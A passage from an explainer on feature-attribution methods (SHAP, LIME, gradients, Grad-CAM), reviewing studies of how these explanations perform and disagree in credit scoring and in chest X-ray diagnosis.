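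TreeSHAP works on models built from decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the features and are common in credit. The program reads the questions and the results at the end of each chain directly from the model's files, so it can calculate exact SHAP values without trying every mixture of feature values. Because this requires white-box access, a lender that trained its own tree model can use TreeSHAP, but one that rents a score from a vendor may have to choose among KernelSHAP, LIME and whatever reasons the vendor supplies. For neural networks, some faster versions of SHAP use gradients.

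TreeSHAP can run without a baseline sample by using the number of training examples that went down each branch. A lender that runs it this way is still choosing a baseline, roughly the people in the training data, perhaps without noticing.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford test

In 2022 and 2023, Blattner and colleagues at Stanford and FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology, tested how well such methods find the reasons for refusals. Seven companies that sell explanation tools took part, and the team added open-source versions of LIME and SHAP. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the work.

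The team trained four models on American credit records to predict whether someone would default within two years of getting a new credit card:

- a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, with 44 features
- a small neural network with the same 44 features
- a larger neural network with 652 features
- XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, also with 652 features

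The models with more features were more accurate. Given one person who defaulted and one who did not, XGBoost would rate the defaulter as riskier about 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression. So a lender has a financial reason to prefer XGBoost, even though it is harder to explain.

The team then picked 3,000 people whose predicted chance of default under XGBoost was above 10%, and treated them as refused. For each person and each model, a tool had to identify the four features that contributed most to the refusal. Five companies did this, and the team added four versions of its own, for a total of nine sets of answers, six from SHAP and three from LIME.

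Nobody knew the correct four features, so the researchers tested faithfulness, which they call fidelity, indirectly. In one test, they looked for the applicant most similar to the refused person on the four named features. If the model approved this "neighbour", something other than those features must have mattered. The test has a weakness, because people who share four unfavourable features probably share others, and the neighbour may be refused for those. The second test avoids this problem by changing only the four named features, in a favourable direction, and measuring how much the predicted risk falls.

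The table gives average results for the two 652-feature models together and for the logistic regression. A good tool scores low on approved neighbours and high on approvals after the change. "Signed SHAP" means the four SHAP versions that picked the features with the largest contributions towards refusal.

| How the four features were chosen | Neighbours approved, 652 features | Approved after the change, 652 features | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Approved after the change, logistic regression |
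|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance on the larger models. The average predicted risk even rose slightly after the changes it suggested. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, and it beat SHAP on the second test. Blattner and colleagues suggest this is because LIME fits a straight line, which suits a nearly linear model. A lender satisfied with LIME on its old regression model would have learned little about how LIME would do on the new one.

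The other two SHAP versions ranked features by the size of the contribution and ignored its direction. They did clearly worse on the larger models, which approved up to 24% of the neighbours, because they could list a feature that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. In the toy score, income contributes +10 and years at the address −10 against the 40-point baseline, so a ranking by size puts them level and might give income as a reason. This one-line programming mistake made more difference than whether the tool was commercial or free.

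Ranking by size also complicates the comparison between the methods, because two of the three LIME versions used it too. It may explain part of LIME's poor results. But even the best LIME version had 20% of neighbours approved on the larger models, against 6% for the worst signed SHAP version, so the ranking is probably not the whole explanation.

Even with the best tool, improving the four features it named led the larger models to approve at most 15% of the refused people. With 652 features, each one has a small effect, and related features normally change together. Someone who pays off a credit card changes their balance, their recent average balance and the share of their credit limit in use, but the test changed only the features the tool had named.

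### Whether the tools named the same reasons

The researchers also counted how many of the four features two tools had in common. Two signed SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the larger models. Two LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3, respectively.

Much of the disagreement among the good tools was over features that were nearly duplicates. For example, one tool might list the change in all monthly balances, while another might list the change in store card balances. When the team sorted the features into 14 broader categories, the signed SHAP tools agreed on an average of 2.3 out of four for the larger models. The features these tools listed were also much more closely correlated than random pairs, while those from the LIME tools were not.

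Lenders translate features into broader phrases such as "length of residence" before they send an applicant a notice. Whether they rank the features before or after grouping them can change which reason comes first. Suppose income contributes −10 to a score, and payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late contribute −6 each. A lender that ranks single features will put income first, but one that first adds up the late payments gets −18 and puts those first. SHAP contributions can be added in this way, and Blattner and colleagues expect grouping to help. They could not test the translation because the credit bureau that supplied the data had required them to hide the names of some features.

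They also compared explanations across models. When XGBoost and the larger neural network assessed the same person, signed SHAP identified the same features only 30% of the time. The two models may have relied on different features, so the disagreement is not necessarily a fault in SHAP. The reasons in a notice have to come from the model that the lender used.

### Advice and fairness checks

An applicant may care more about how to be approved next year than about why the lender refused. Five companies tried to find changes that would get the 3,000 people approved, in some cases by searching for a counterfactual explanation. For the logistic regression, they suggested an average of eight changes per person, which would have worked for 80% of people. For XGBoost they suggested 62 changes, which worked for 36%, and for the larger neural network 137 changes, which worked for 27%. The most successful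 answer for the neural network needed an average of 538 changes and still failed for about a quarter of the people.

Many of the changes were also unrealistic. Depending on the model, between a quarter and two-fifths were larger than any the team had seen in a year of real data. Part of the difficulty was that the sample included people far above the 10% risk limit, who may have had no realistic route to approval within a year.

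Most of the features in this advice were not ones the same companies had given as reasons. For XGBoost, the typical overlap was one feature out of four, and more than a third of people had no overlap. So an accurate list of reasons can satisfy the US rule and still be poor advice. The study used old records and no applicant read the results, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation would have affected anyone's trust in the lender.

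A further task was to help lenders make their models fairer to Black and Hispanic applicants. Some tools could identify features that accounted for much of the gap between groups. Removing those features, as two participants recommended, did not produce fairer models and often made the predictions much worse, according to an earlier workshop paper also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022). When a model has hundreds of related features, the remaining ones can probably supply most of the same information. Programs that automatically searched many alternative models for accurate ones with small gaps between groups did much better, and they did not depend on an explanation of the original model.

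The tools could also find features behind changes in a model's behaviour on data from a different period, which is useful for monitoring. But no tool was best at everything. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a shorter overview of the project, advises lenders to choose a tool for the particular model and task.

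## Why feature-scoring methods disagree, and what they cannot show

In the FinRegLab and Stanford test, two good SHAP tools that explained the same refusal by the same large model shared, on average, fewer than two of their four features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named such conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often they arise between methods, and asked what practitioners do about them.

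### What data scientists count as disagreement

The team interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, all of whom used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described two explanations of a loan refusal, in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second. The data scientist thought the prediction should be trusted only under the first explanation, so trust in the model depended on which method someone had run.

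Most of the 25 people said two methods disagreed if they gave different top features (21 people), different directions of effect for those features (19) or a different order (18). Sixteen also compared how the methods ordered particular features, such as salary and credit score. All but one of the 25 thought the raw scores were not comparable, because LIME and SHAP calculate different quantities.

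Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The original toy credit score shows how they work. A plain gradient gives how many points one more unit of each feature would add, which is 10 for income, 5 for years at the address and −20 for missed payments. Another method, gradient × input, multiplies these by the refused applicant's values and gives 30, 10 and −20. The gradient ranks missed payments first and income second, and gradient × input reverses them. In the table, the first four measures use the top two features and the other two use all three.

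| Measure | What it counts | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same direction | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
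| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 0.67 |

Both lists are correct. The gradient measures how much the score would change if a feature increased by one unit, and gradient × input measures how many points each feature contributed to the score.

### How often the methods conflicted

The team compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the two gradient methods above, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input) and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input). They applied these to models trained on:

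- COMPAS, records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features
- German Credit, records of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features
- AG News, about 127,600 sentences from news articles
- ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Agreement on the top five features looked better, partly because there were only seven features in total, so two random lists of five would share about 3.6 on average. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more features, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

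The methods disagreed more on text. The team compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence, and most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of them in the same position. On images, agreement depended on what the methods scored. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole patches and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

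On COMPAS, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The toy score suggests why, since on a linear model SmoothGrad gives exactly the gradient, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives exactly gradient × input. Much of the disagreement may therefore have arisen because the two pairs measure different things.

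### How practitioners settled conflicts

In an online study, 25 people from universities and companies each looked at five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. When they saw a disagreement, they could choose either method or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts that involved it and gradient × input in 7%.

The participants' reasons were mostly about the methods' reputations. A third of the answers cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit tables. Another 32% preferred the explanation that better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when the explanation is meant to find faults. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. Someone who expected the number of earlier offences to matter might have rejected that explanation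 as implausible.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used their own rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### Cancer images and retrained models

*AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (Yesil Science, August 2026) reported that tools that explain cancer diagnoses "cannot agree on what matters most". The study it covered, *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026), is more positive. It applied LIME, SHAP and two gradient heatmap methods, GradCAM and GradCAM++, to three networks that detect breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue.

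The study compared two heatmaps by doubling the area that both marked and dividing it by the sum of the two marked areas. The average for each pair of methods was between 0.52 and 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. Da Silva takes the higher figures as evidence that the methods found what the networks used. That may be right, but two random maps that each covered half of an image would score about 0.5, so the lower figures are weak evidence of agreement unless the marked areas were small.

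The study found that the best method depends on the test. GradCAM++ matched the areas marked by pathologists most closely, while SHAP did best on tests of faithfulness. A pathologist's marks show where the cancer is, but a network could detect it from something else.

Explanations can also change when the method stays the same. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines how scores for flood detection from radar images shift with the way a method removes parts of the image. *Signal or noise?* compares networks that read electrocardiograms, retrained from different random starting points. The networks all performed well, but the correlation between their heatmaps was only 0.52. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that scores can differ even between models that make the same predictions, if the models are of different types.

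*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that part of this problem is unavoidable. When two features carry nearly the same information, as income and the ratio of debt to income often do, training can produce equally good models in which the two rank in opposite orders. The lender's ranking must then either flip when the model is retrained or be wrong about one of the models. The only way to avoid this choice is to declare the features tied. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

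They propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models, which brings the flips below 1%. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features generally matter, but not a refusal notice, which concerns a single model.

Other remedies deal with disagreement between methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training the model itself so that the methods agree about it. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to features that interact or depend on each other, so it looks for groups of inputs on which explanations agree. In the toy score with the extra 12-point penalty, one such group would be applicants with at least three years at their address, because the penalty never applies to them and their score is a plain sum.

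### Completeness and linearity

Even when every method agrees, the scores may not answer the reader's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for all methods that have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores of all the features add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over the baseline. The previous section called this local accuracy.
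- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the one the method would give to that feature's function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME and the plain gradient do not.

When a model has only one feature, completeness determines that feature's score, because there are no other features to share it with. Suppose a lender scores people on income alone, the applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, and the baseline is two people who earn 1,000 and 5,000 euros. The table shows the points that five possible models give at each income.

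| Model | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | Baseline average | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Falling | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Flat | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Rising, altered above 4,000 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Falling, altered above 4,000 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | −10 | 20 | +10 |

A score of 0 can come from a model whose output rises with income, falls with it or doesn't depend on it. A score of +10 can come from either a rising or a falling model. The two rising models are identical between 2,000 and 4,000 euros, but their scores differ because their outputs differ at 5,000.

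### The impossibility theorem

The theorem generalises this example. It considers a user who wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows near a particular input, for example whether the output rises or falls with income. The user sees only the scores and applies some rule to them. Two numbers describe how good the rule is. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the rule correctly picks the first. Its sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. For every complete and linear method and every possible rule:

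specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the explanation and flips a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The scores therefore cannot guarantee anything better than guessing.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about, as the incomes of 1,000 and 5,000 do here. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and for them SHAP does reveal the direction.

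The proof follows the last two rows of the table. It starts with a model that rises near the applicant and an arbitrary target score. Completeness fixes the baseline average that would produce this score, and changing the model's slope outside the range produces that average without affecting anything inside it. With several features, linearity allows the same adjustment for each one separately. The same steps can give a model that falls near the applicant the same target scores. The two models then have identical explanations, so the rule outputs "falling" with the same probability, h, for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most h and its specificity at most 1 − h.

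The theorem does not show that completeness and linearity contradict each other, although Caraker and colleagues summarise it that way. SHAP has both.

It also concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied averages as well. They took simple one-feature formulas of the form a × xⁿ − x, with a chosen at random, and showed that under a suitable baseline the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at x = 1 more than a quarter of the time.

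They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five with tabular data and three with images. To get the right answers to compare the methods against, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

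LIME did better here, while SHAP did far better on the larger models in the FinRegLab and Stanford test. These results need not conflict, because the tasks were different. The FinRegLab and Stanford task was to identify the four features that together had counted most towards a refusal, while the task here was to show what a small change to a single feature would do. A team that chose its method from either result could pick the wrong one for the other task.

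### What follows for advice and for finding faults

Recourse is advice on what to change to get a different decision. With the falling model in the last row of the table, a higher income would lower the model's output, although a refused applicant who saw a score of +10 for income would naturally assume that earning more would help. SHAP can still support a refusal notice, because the notice does not have to predict the effect of a change.

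A spurious feature is one the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The danger is that an auditor may take a score of zero as proof that the model ignores the watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues found the same kind of inference in a study of cancer trials, which concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion may be true, but Shapley values near zero don't guarantee it.

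These failures can happen without bad intent, but a model's owner can also manipulate attribution methods, according to several studies cited in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025).

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether 500 euros more income would help, the lender scores the same application with an income of 3,500 euros. Although the three models have the same SHAP score, this one extra run distinguishes them, because the rising model returns 35 points, the falling one 25 and the flat one 30.

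Showing that a model ignores a feature takes more runs, because the output might change at a value nobody tried. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and the auditor wants to detect a change of at least ε in the output within a distance δ. The authors' test tries n random values in that range. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with probability:

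1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of success, so five runs detect the dependence 92% of the time. For a watermark that covers ten pixels, the test needs about 20,000 runs because it has to search combinations of pixel values. That is still fewer than the 300,000 runs in the earlier KernelSHAP example.

This works with black-box access, but the auditor has to know L or an upper limit on it, which is hard to obtain for a large neural network. The work required also grows exponentially with the number of features, and the auditor must already suspect the watermark. A feature attribution may still help by suggesting what to test.

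### Simpler models and other axioms

One reply to the theorem is to limit the models. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the output alone allows. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can put every applicant in a sample in a separate compartment, so it can give them any scores without changing the SHAP values for the decision being explained. A tree with at most K questions in a row has at most 2ᴷ compartments. When that is too few to separate the applicants, the SHAP values restrict what the tree can predict elsewhere.

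Likewise, gradients are informative only if they cannot change arbitrarily fast. A counterfactual explanation is informative about complicated models only if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because then no smaller change would alter the decision.

So a lender could make its explanations more useful by also disclosing a limit on the model's complexity. But an explanation counts as informative even if it rules out only a few possible models, which may not help anyone contest a refusal. The limit may also be of little use for XGBoost, because its many shallow trees can together behave like one very deep tree.

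Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, question the properties themselves. They show that when a model is nearly linear, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the rule that an unused feature gets zero will give scores close to gradient × input. They keep only linearity and start from the simplest possible model, which returns 1 inside a box of feature values and 0 outside it. After choosing scores for a single box, they approximate the real model by a sum of many small boxes and add up the scores.

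With one natural choice for the boxes and two features that each run from 0 to 1, the score of the first feature becomes:

φ₁ = ∫ f(x₁, y) dy, for y from 0 to 1

This score is the model's average output when the first feature keeps the applicant's value and the other varies, which is one point on a partial dependence plot. It avoids the baseline but still does not show direction. With only one feature, the score is the model's output, so all five models in the income table would get 30. A reader would need the whole plot to see whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases.

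### When methods answer different questions

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods often calculate different quantities. Their survey traces the differences to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, and what it means for a feature to be absent. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

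Absence is the least obvious of these. SHAP software can remove an applicant's income by substituting the incomes of people in general, or only of people who resemble the applicant in other ways. If the applicant pays a high rent, the second group will probably have higher incomes. The two versions agree only when the features are independent, which they rarely are in credit data.

This explains the split between gradient methods on COMPAS well. It doesn't explain why rankings flip when the lender retrains its model, since the method and its settings stay the same. It also doesn't address the impossibility theorem, because even exact SHAP values don't show an applicant whether a higher income would help.

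Agreement between methods can mislead too, if the reader's question is about the world rather than the model. Suppose the income column includes reimbursed travel expenses, which another column lists separately. The expenses are unrelated to whether someone repays a loan, but a good model subtracts them from income, so they affect its output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressors and lists LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give them importance. All of these methods would be faithful to the model, but a loan officer who concluded from them that people with high travel expenses are a credit risk would be wrong.

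## Explaining chest X-ray diagnoses to physicians

By 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 190 AI programs for radiology, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). A program that reads chest X-rays may report pneumonia and show a heatmap (also called a saliency map), which colours the parts of the image that most affected its output. The heatmap is meant to help a physician notice if the program relied on the wrong part.

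The physician needs a local explanation of a decision about an image and has perhaps half a minute to review it. Unlike the refused loan applicant, the physician can check the model's output against the X-ray, so a good explanation should make that check easier.

### How heatmaps work

The simplest heatmap uses the plain gradient. If F(x) is the model's score for pneumonia on image x, the heat at pixel i is:

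∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

A gradient heatmap shows how fast the model's score changes as each pixel gets brighter, and it can miss the evidence entirely. Suppose a toy model scores a shadow by its density. The score rises from 0 to 1 as the density rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for anything denser. For a shadow of density 2, the gradient is zero because a slightly denser shadow would get the same score. The heatmap therefore leaves the shadow blank, even though the shadow produced the diagnosis.

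Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a function like this one to show the problem, and proposed Integrated Gradients to solve it. Their method starts from a baseline image x′, usually an all-black one, changes it gradually into the real image, and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα, for α from 0 to 1

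In the toy model, the density goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that average by the change in density gives 1, the whole score. In practice, the method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image.

The black baseline is a poor fit for X-rays. The first factor in the formula is zero for any black pixel, so that pixel gets no heat even if it affects the model's output. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space around the lung, and air looks dark on an X-ray. The darkest parts of the evidence for a pneumothorax would therefore get little or no heat.

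Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with larger units than pixels. The image networks they studied, called convolutional networks, turn a picture into a stack of small grids known as feature maps, each of which records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM gives each feature map Aₖ a weight, which is the average effect of its values on the score y for the finding, and then adds up the weighted maps:

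αₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Here is an invented case with four positions and two feature maps, with weights of 2 and −1.

| Position | First map | Second map | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Upper right | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

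Because negative sums become zero, the physician can't tell the two areas that counted against the finding from the one that had no effect. The grids are also coarse, 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Software stretches and smooths the grid to cover the X-ray, which can make the result look more precise than it is.

All three methods need access to the model's internals. The first two use gradients with respect to the pixels, and Grad-CAM uses the feature maps and their gradients. A hospital that buys a closed product must either use the vendor's heatmap or turn to a black-box method, such as covering one patch of the image at a time and rerunning the model. Selvaraju and colleagues found that covering patches produced maps very similar to Grad-CAM's but took far more computation.

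### Why a pixel makes a poor reason

An X-ray shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels still has 102,400 inputs. The pixel in row 120 and column 85 may show lung in one patient and rib in the next, whereas an income column holds the same kind of information for every applicant. Averaging that pixel's importance scores over many patients therefore gives no useful global explanation. A counterfactual explanation about one pixel wouldn't be useful either, because no disease brightens only one pixel.

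Combining pixels into regions makes a heatmap readable, but a region shows only a location. A loan applicant who reads "one missed payment" learns what counted against them. A physician who sees a red patch over the lower left lung can't tell which feature of the shadow mattered, and the patch could fit pneumonia, fluid or a collapsed lung. A measurement, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest, would be closer to a column in the loan data.

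### Heatmaps from randomised networks

A heatmap can look convincing even when it has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects the model should change.

Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the team randomised the network. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, also stayed the same. This result is hard to reconcile with an earlier report by Selvaraju and colleagues that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger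 network from a weaker one.

The Integrated Gradients map of a bird still showed the bird after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had lost almost all resemblance to the original. The bird remained visible partly because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which copies the picture itself into the heatmap when the baseline is black.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a heatmap stayed the same after someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, it could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

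*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the images and the task, which makes the verdicts on particular methods less certain. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label. In an ordinary photograph, the main object may be almost the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one could produce similar maps.

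### Comparison with radiologists' markings

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group marked the same X-rays to show how well human experts did. A heatmap scored a hit if its hottest pixel fell inside the reference outline.

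Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists', and its overlap with the reference outlines was about a quarter lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

Given one X-ray with a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and one without, the network would score the first higher about 97% of the time. Yet the heatmap's hottest pixel fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Either the heatmap misrepresented the network, or the network was using something other than the device. Saporta and colleagues could not tell which. If the network was using something else, the heatmap would be faithful, and the physician ought to know what it shows.

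*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by changing the model. Its network cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately, and averages the scores. The map of squares therefore shows the scores that produced the result, although it doesn't show how the network arrived at each score. The network was almost exactly as accurate as an ordinary network of the same type. Its maps had a hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network.

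A map that correctly showed each square's contribution still missed the radiologists' outline about half the time. This suggests that some of the misses in other studies came from the models, not the heatmaps. Wienholt and colleagues note that earlier networks sometimes detected pneumonia from the small "L" and "R" markers that show the patient's left and right.

A more direct test of faithfulness is to alter the areas a heatmap marks and see how far the model's score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tested seven methods this way on a model that reads breast MRI scans. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best at explaining a particular diagnosis, but which of the two ranked first depended on how the test was set up.

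### Heatmaps at a new hospital

Models often do worse at a new hospital, which is when a physician would most need a warning. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested the networks on other NIH X-rays and on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. There were many errors to catch, since between 47% and 66% of the findings a network reported were false, depending on the network and the site.

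Grad-CAM again located findings less often than radiologists, with a hit rate of at most 0.575 against their 0.888. To see whether the maps could still expose errors, the team calculated how far each one concentrated on the chest:

concentration = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of an image and contains 90% of the heat, the ratio of heat to area is 1.5. A low ratio would mean that much of the heat lay on the background, the patient's arms or a marker.

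Maps for false findings were about as concentrated as maps for true ones. In pairs of one true and one false finding from the convolutional network at NIH, the true finding had the more concentrated map 48% of the time, where 50% is chance. The model's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the threshold for reporting a finding, was higher for the true finding in 65% of pairs.

In Hanoi, heatmap concentration was somewhat useful, at 62%, but confidence still did better, at 69%. Keeping only the more confident half of the findings would have cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps would have cut it to 50%. At NIH, selecting by heatmap concentration would have slightly raised the share of false findings. A warning system that the team tuned at NIH using both confidence and heatmaps did worse in Hanoi than one that ignored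 the heatmaps. Heatmap concentration from LIME and SHAP shifted in the same direction between NIH and Hanoi.

A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that raises the network's disease score, so the heatmap highlights the chest too. For many convolutional networks, Grad-CAM also can't serve as an independent check on the diagnosis. If the network's last step averages each feature map and takes a weighted sum of those averages, the score is the total of the "weighted sum" column in the earlier table (1 in that example) plus a constant, and the heatmap only shows where that same evidence is in the image.

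Both networks passed the weight-randomisation test, so a heatmap can depend on what the model has learned and still not help catch its mistakes. But Chapagai and colleagues measured only one property of the maps, and no physician looked at them. A radiologist might notice something subtler, such as heat on an old rib fracture.

### Highlighted regions or similar images

An example-based explanation shows the physician another X-ray that the model treats as similar. One way to find it uses the list of numbers, h(x), that a network computes for an image just before its last step. A program searches the training images t that have the predicted diagnosis and picks the one with the closest list:

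minimise the distance between h(x) and h(t)

Explaining a diagnosis by showing similar X-rays from other patients requires access to the model's internals and permission to show those images. Some networks instead learn typical image patches for each disease and base the diagnosis on how well a new image matches them, so the comparison is part of the model. With both methods, the physician has to work out what makes the images similar, and the network might be matching them on the "L" marker that shows the patient's left side rather than on signs of disease.

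Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared highlighted regions with similar images as explanations in a 2022 randomised experiment, published in *Radiology* in November 2024. The participants were 220 US physicians, mostly still in training. Radiologists made up 132 of the 220, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine.

Each physician read eight chest X-rays on a website. For each one, they saw the X-ray and a short clinical history, then a suggested diagnosis from an assistant called ChestAId, which they could accept, edit or reject. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong, each with a randomly chosen confidence level between 65% and 94%. One group saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that ChestAId had found the patient's X-ray similar to it.

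ChestAId was a simulation. Radiologists prepared its advice, and three of them drew the boxes and chose the example images. The experiment therefore tested how physicians respond to well-made explanations. It could not test whether explanations faithfully show how a model reached its advice, because no model was involved. Grad-CAM would often have marked a different area from the one the radiologists boxed.

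The study calls the boxes "local" explanations and the example images "global", on the grounds that the examples convey how the assistant works in general. But the radiologists chose each example for one patient's X-ray, so the examples are also local under the definitions of Innani and colleagues. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of local explanation and did not test a global one, such as an account of which diseases the assistant tends to miss.

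| | Highlighted region | Similar image |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on the advice when it was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on the advice when it was wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

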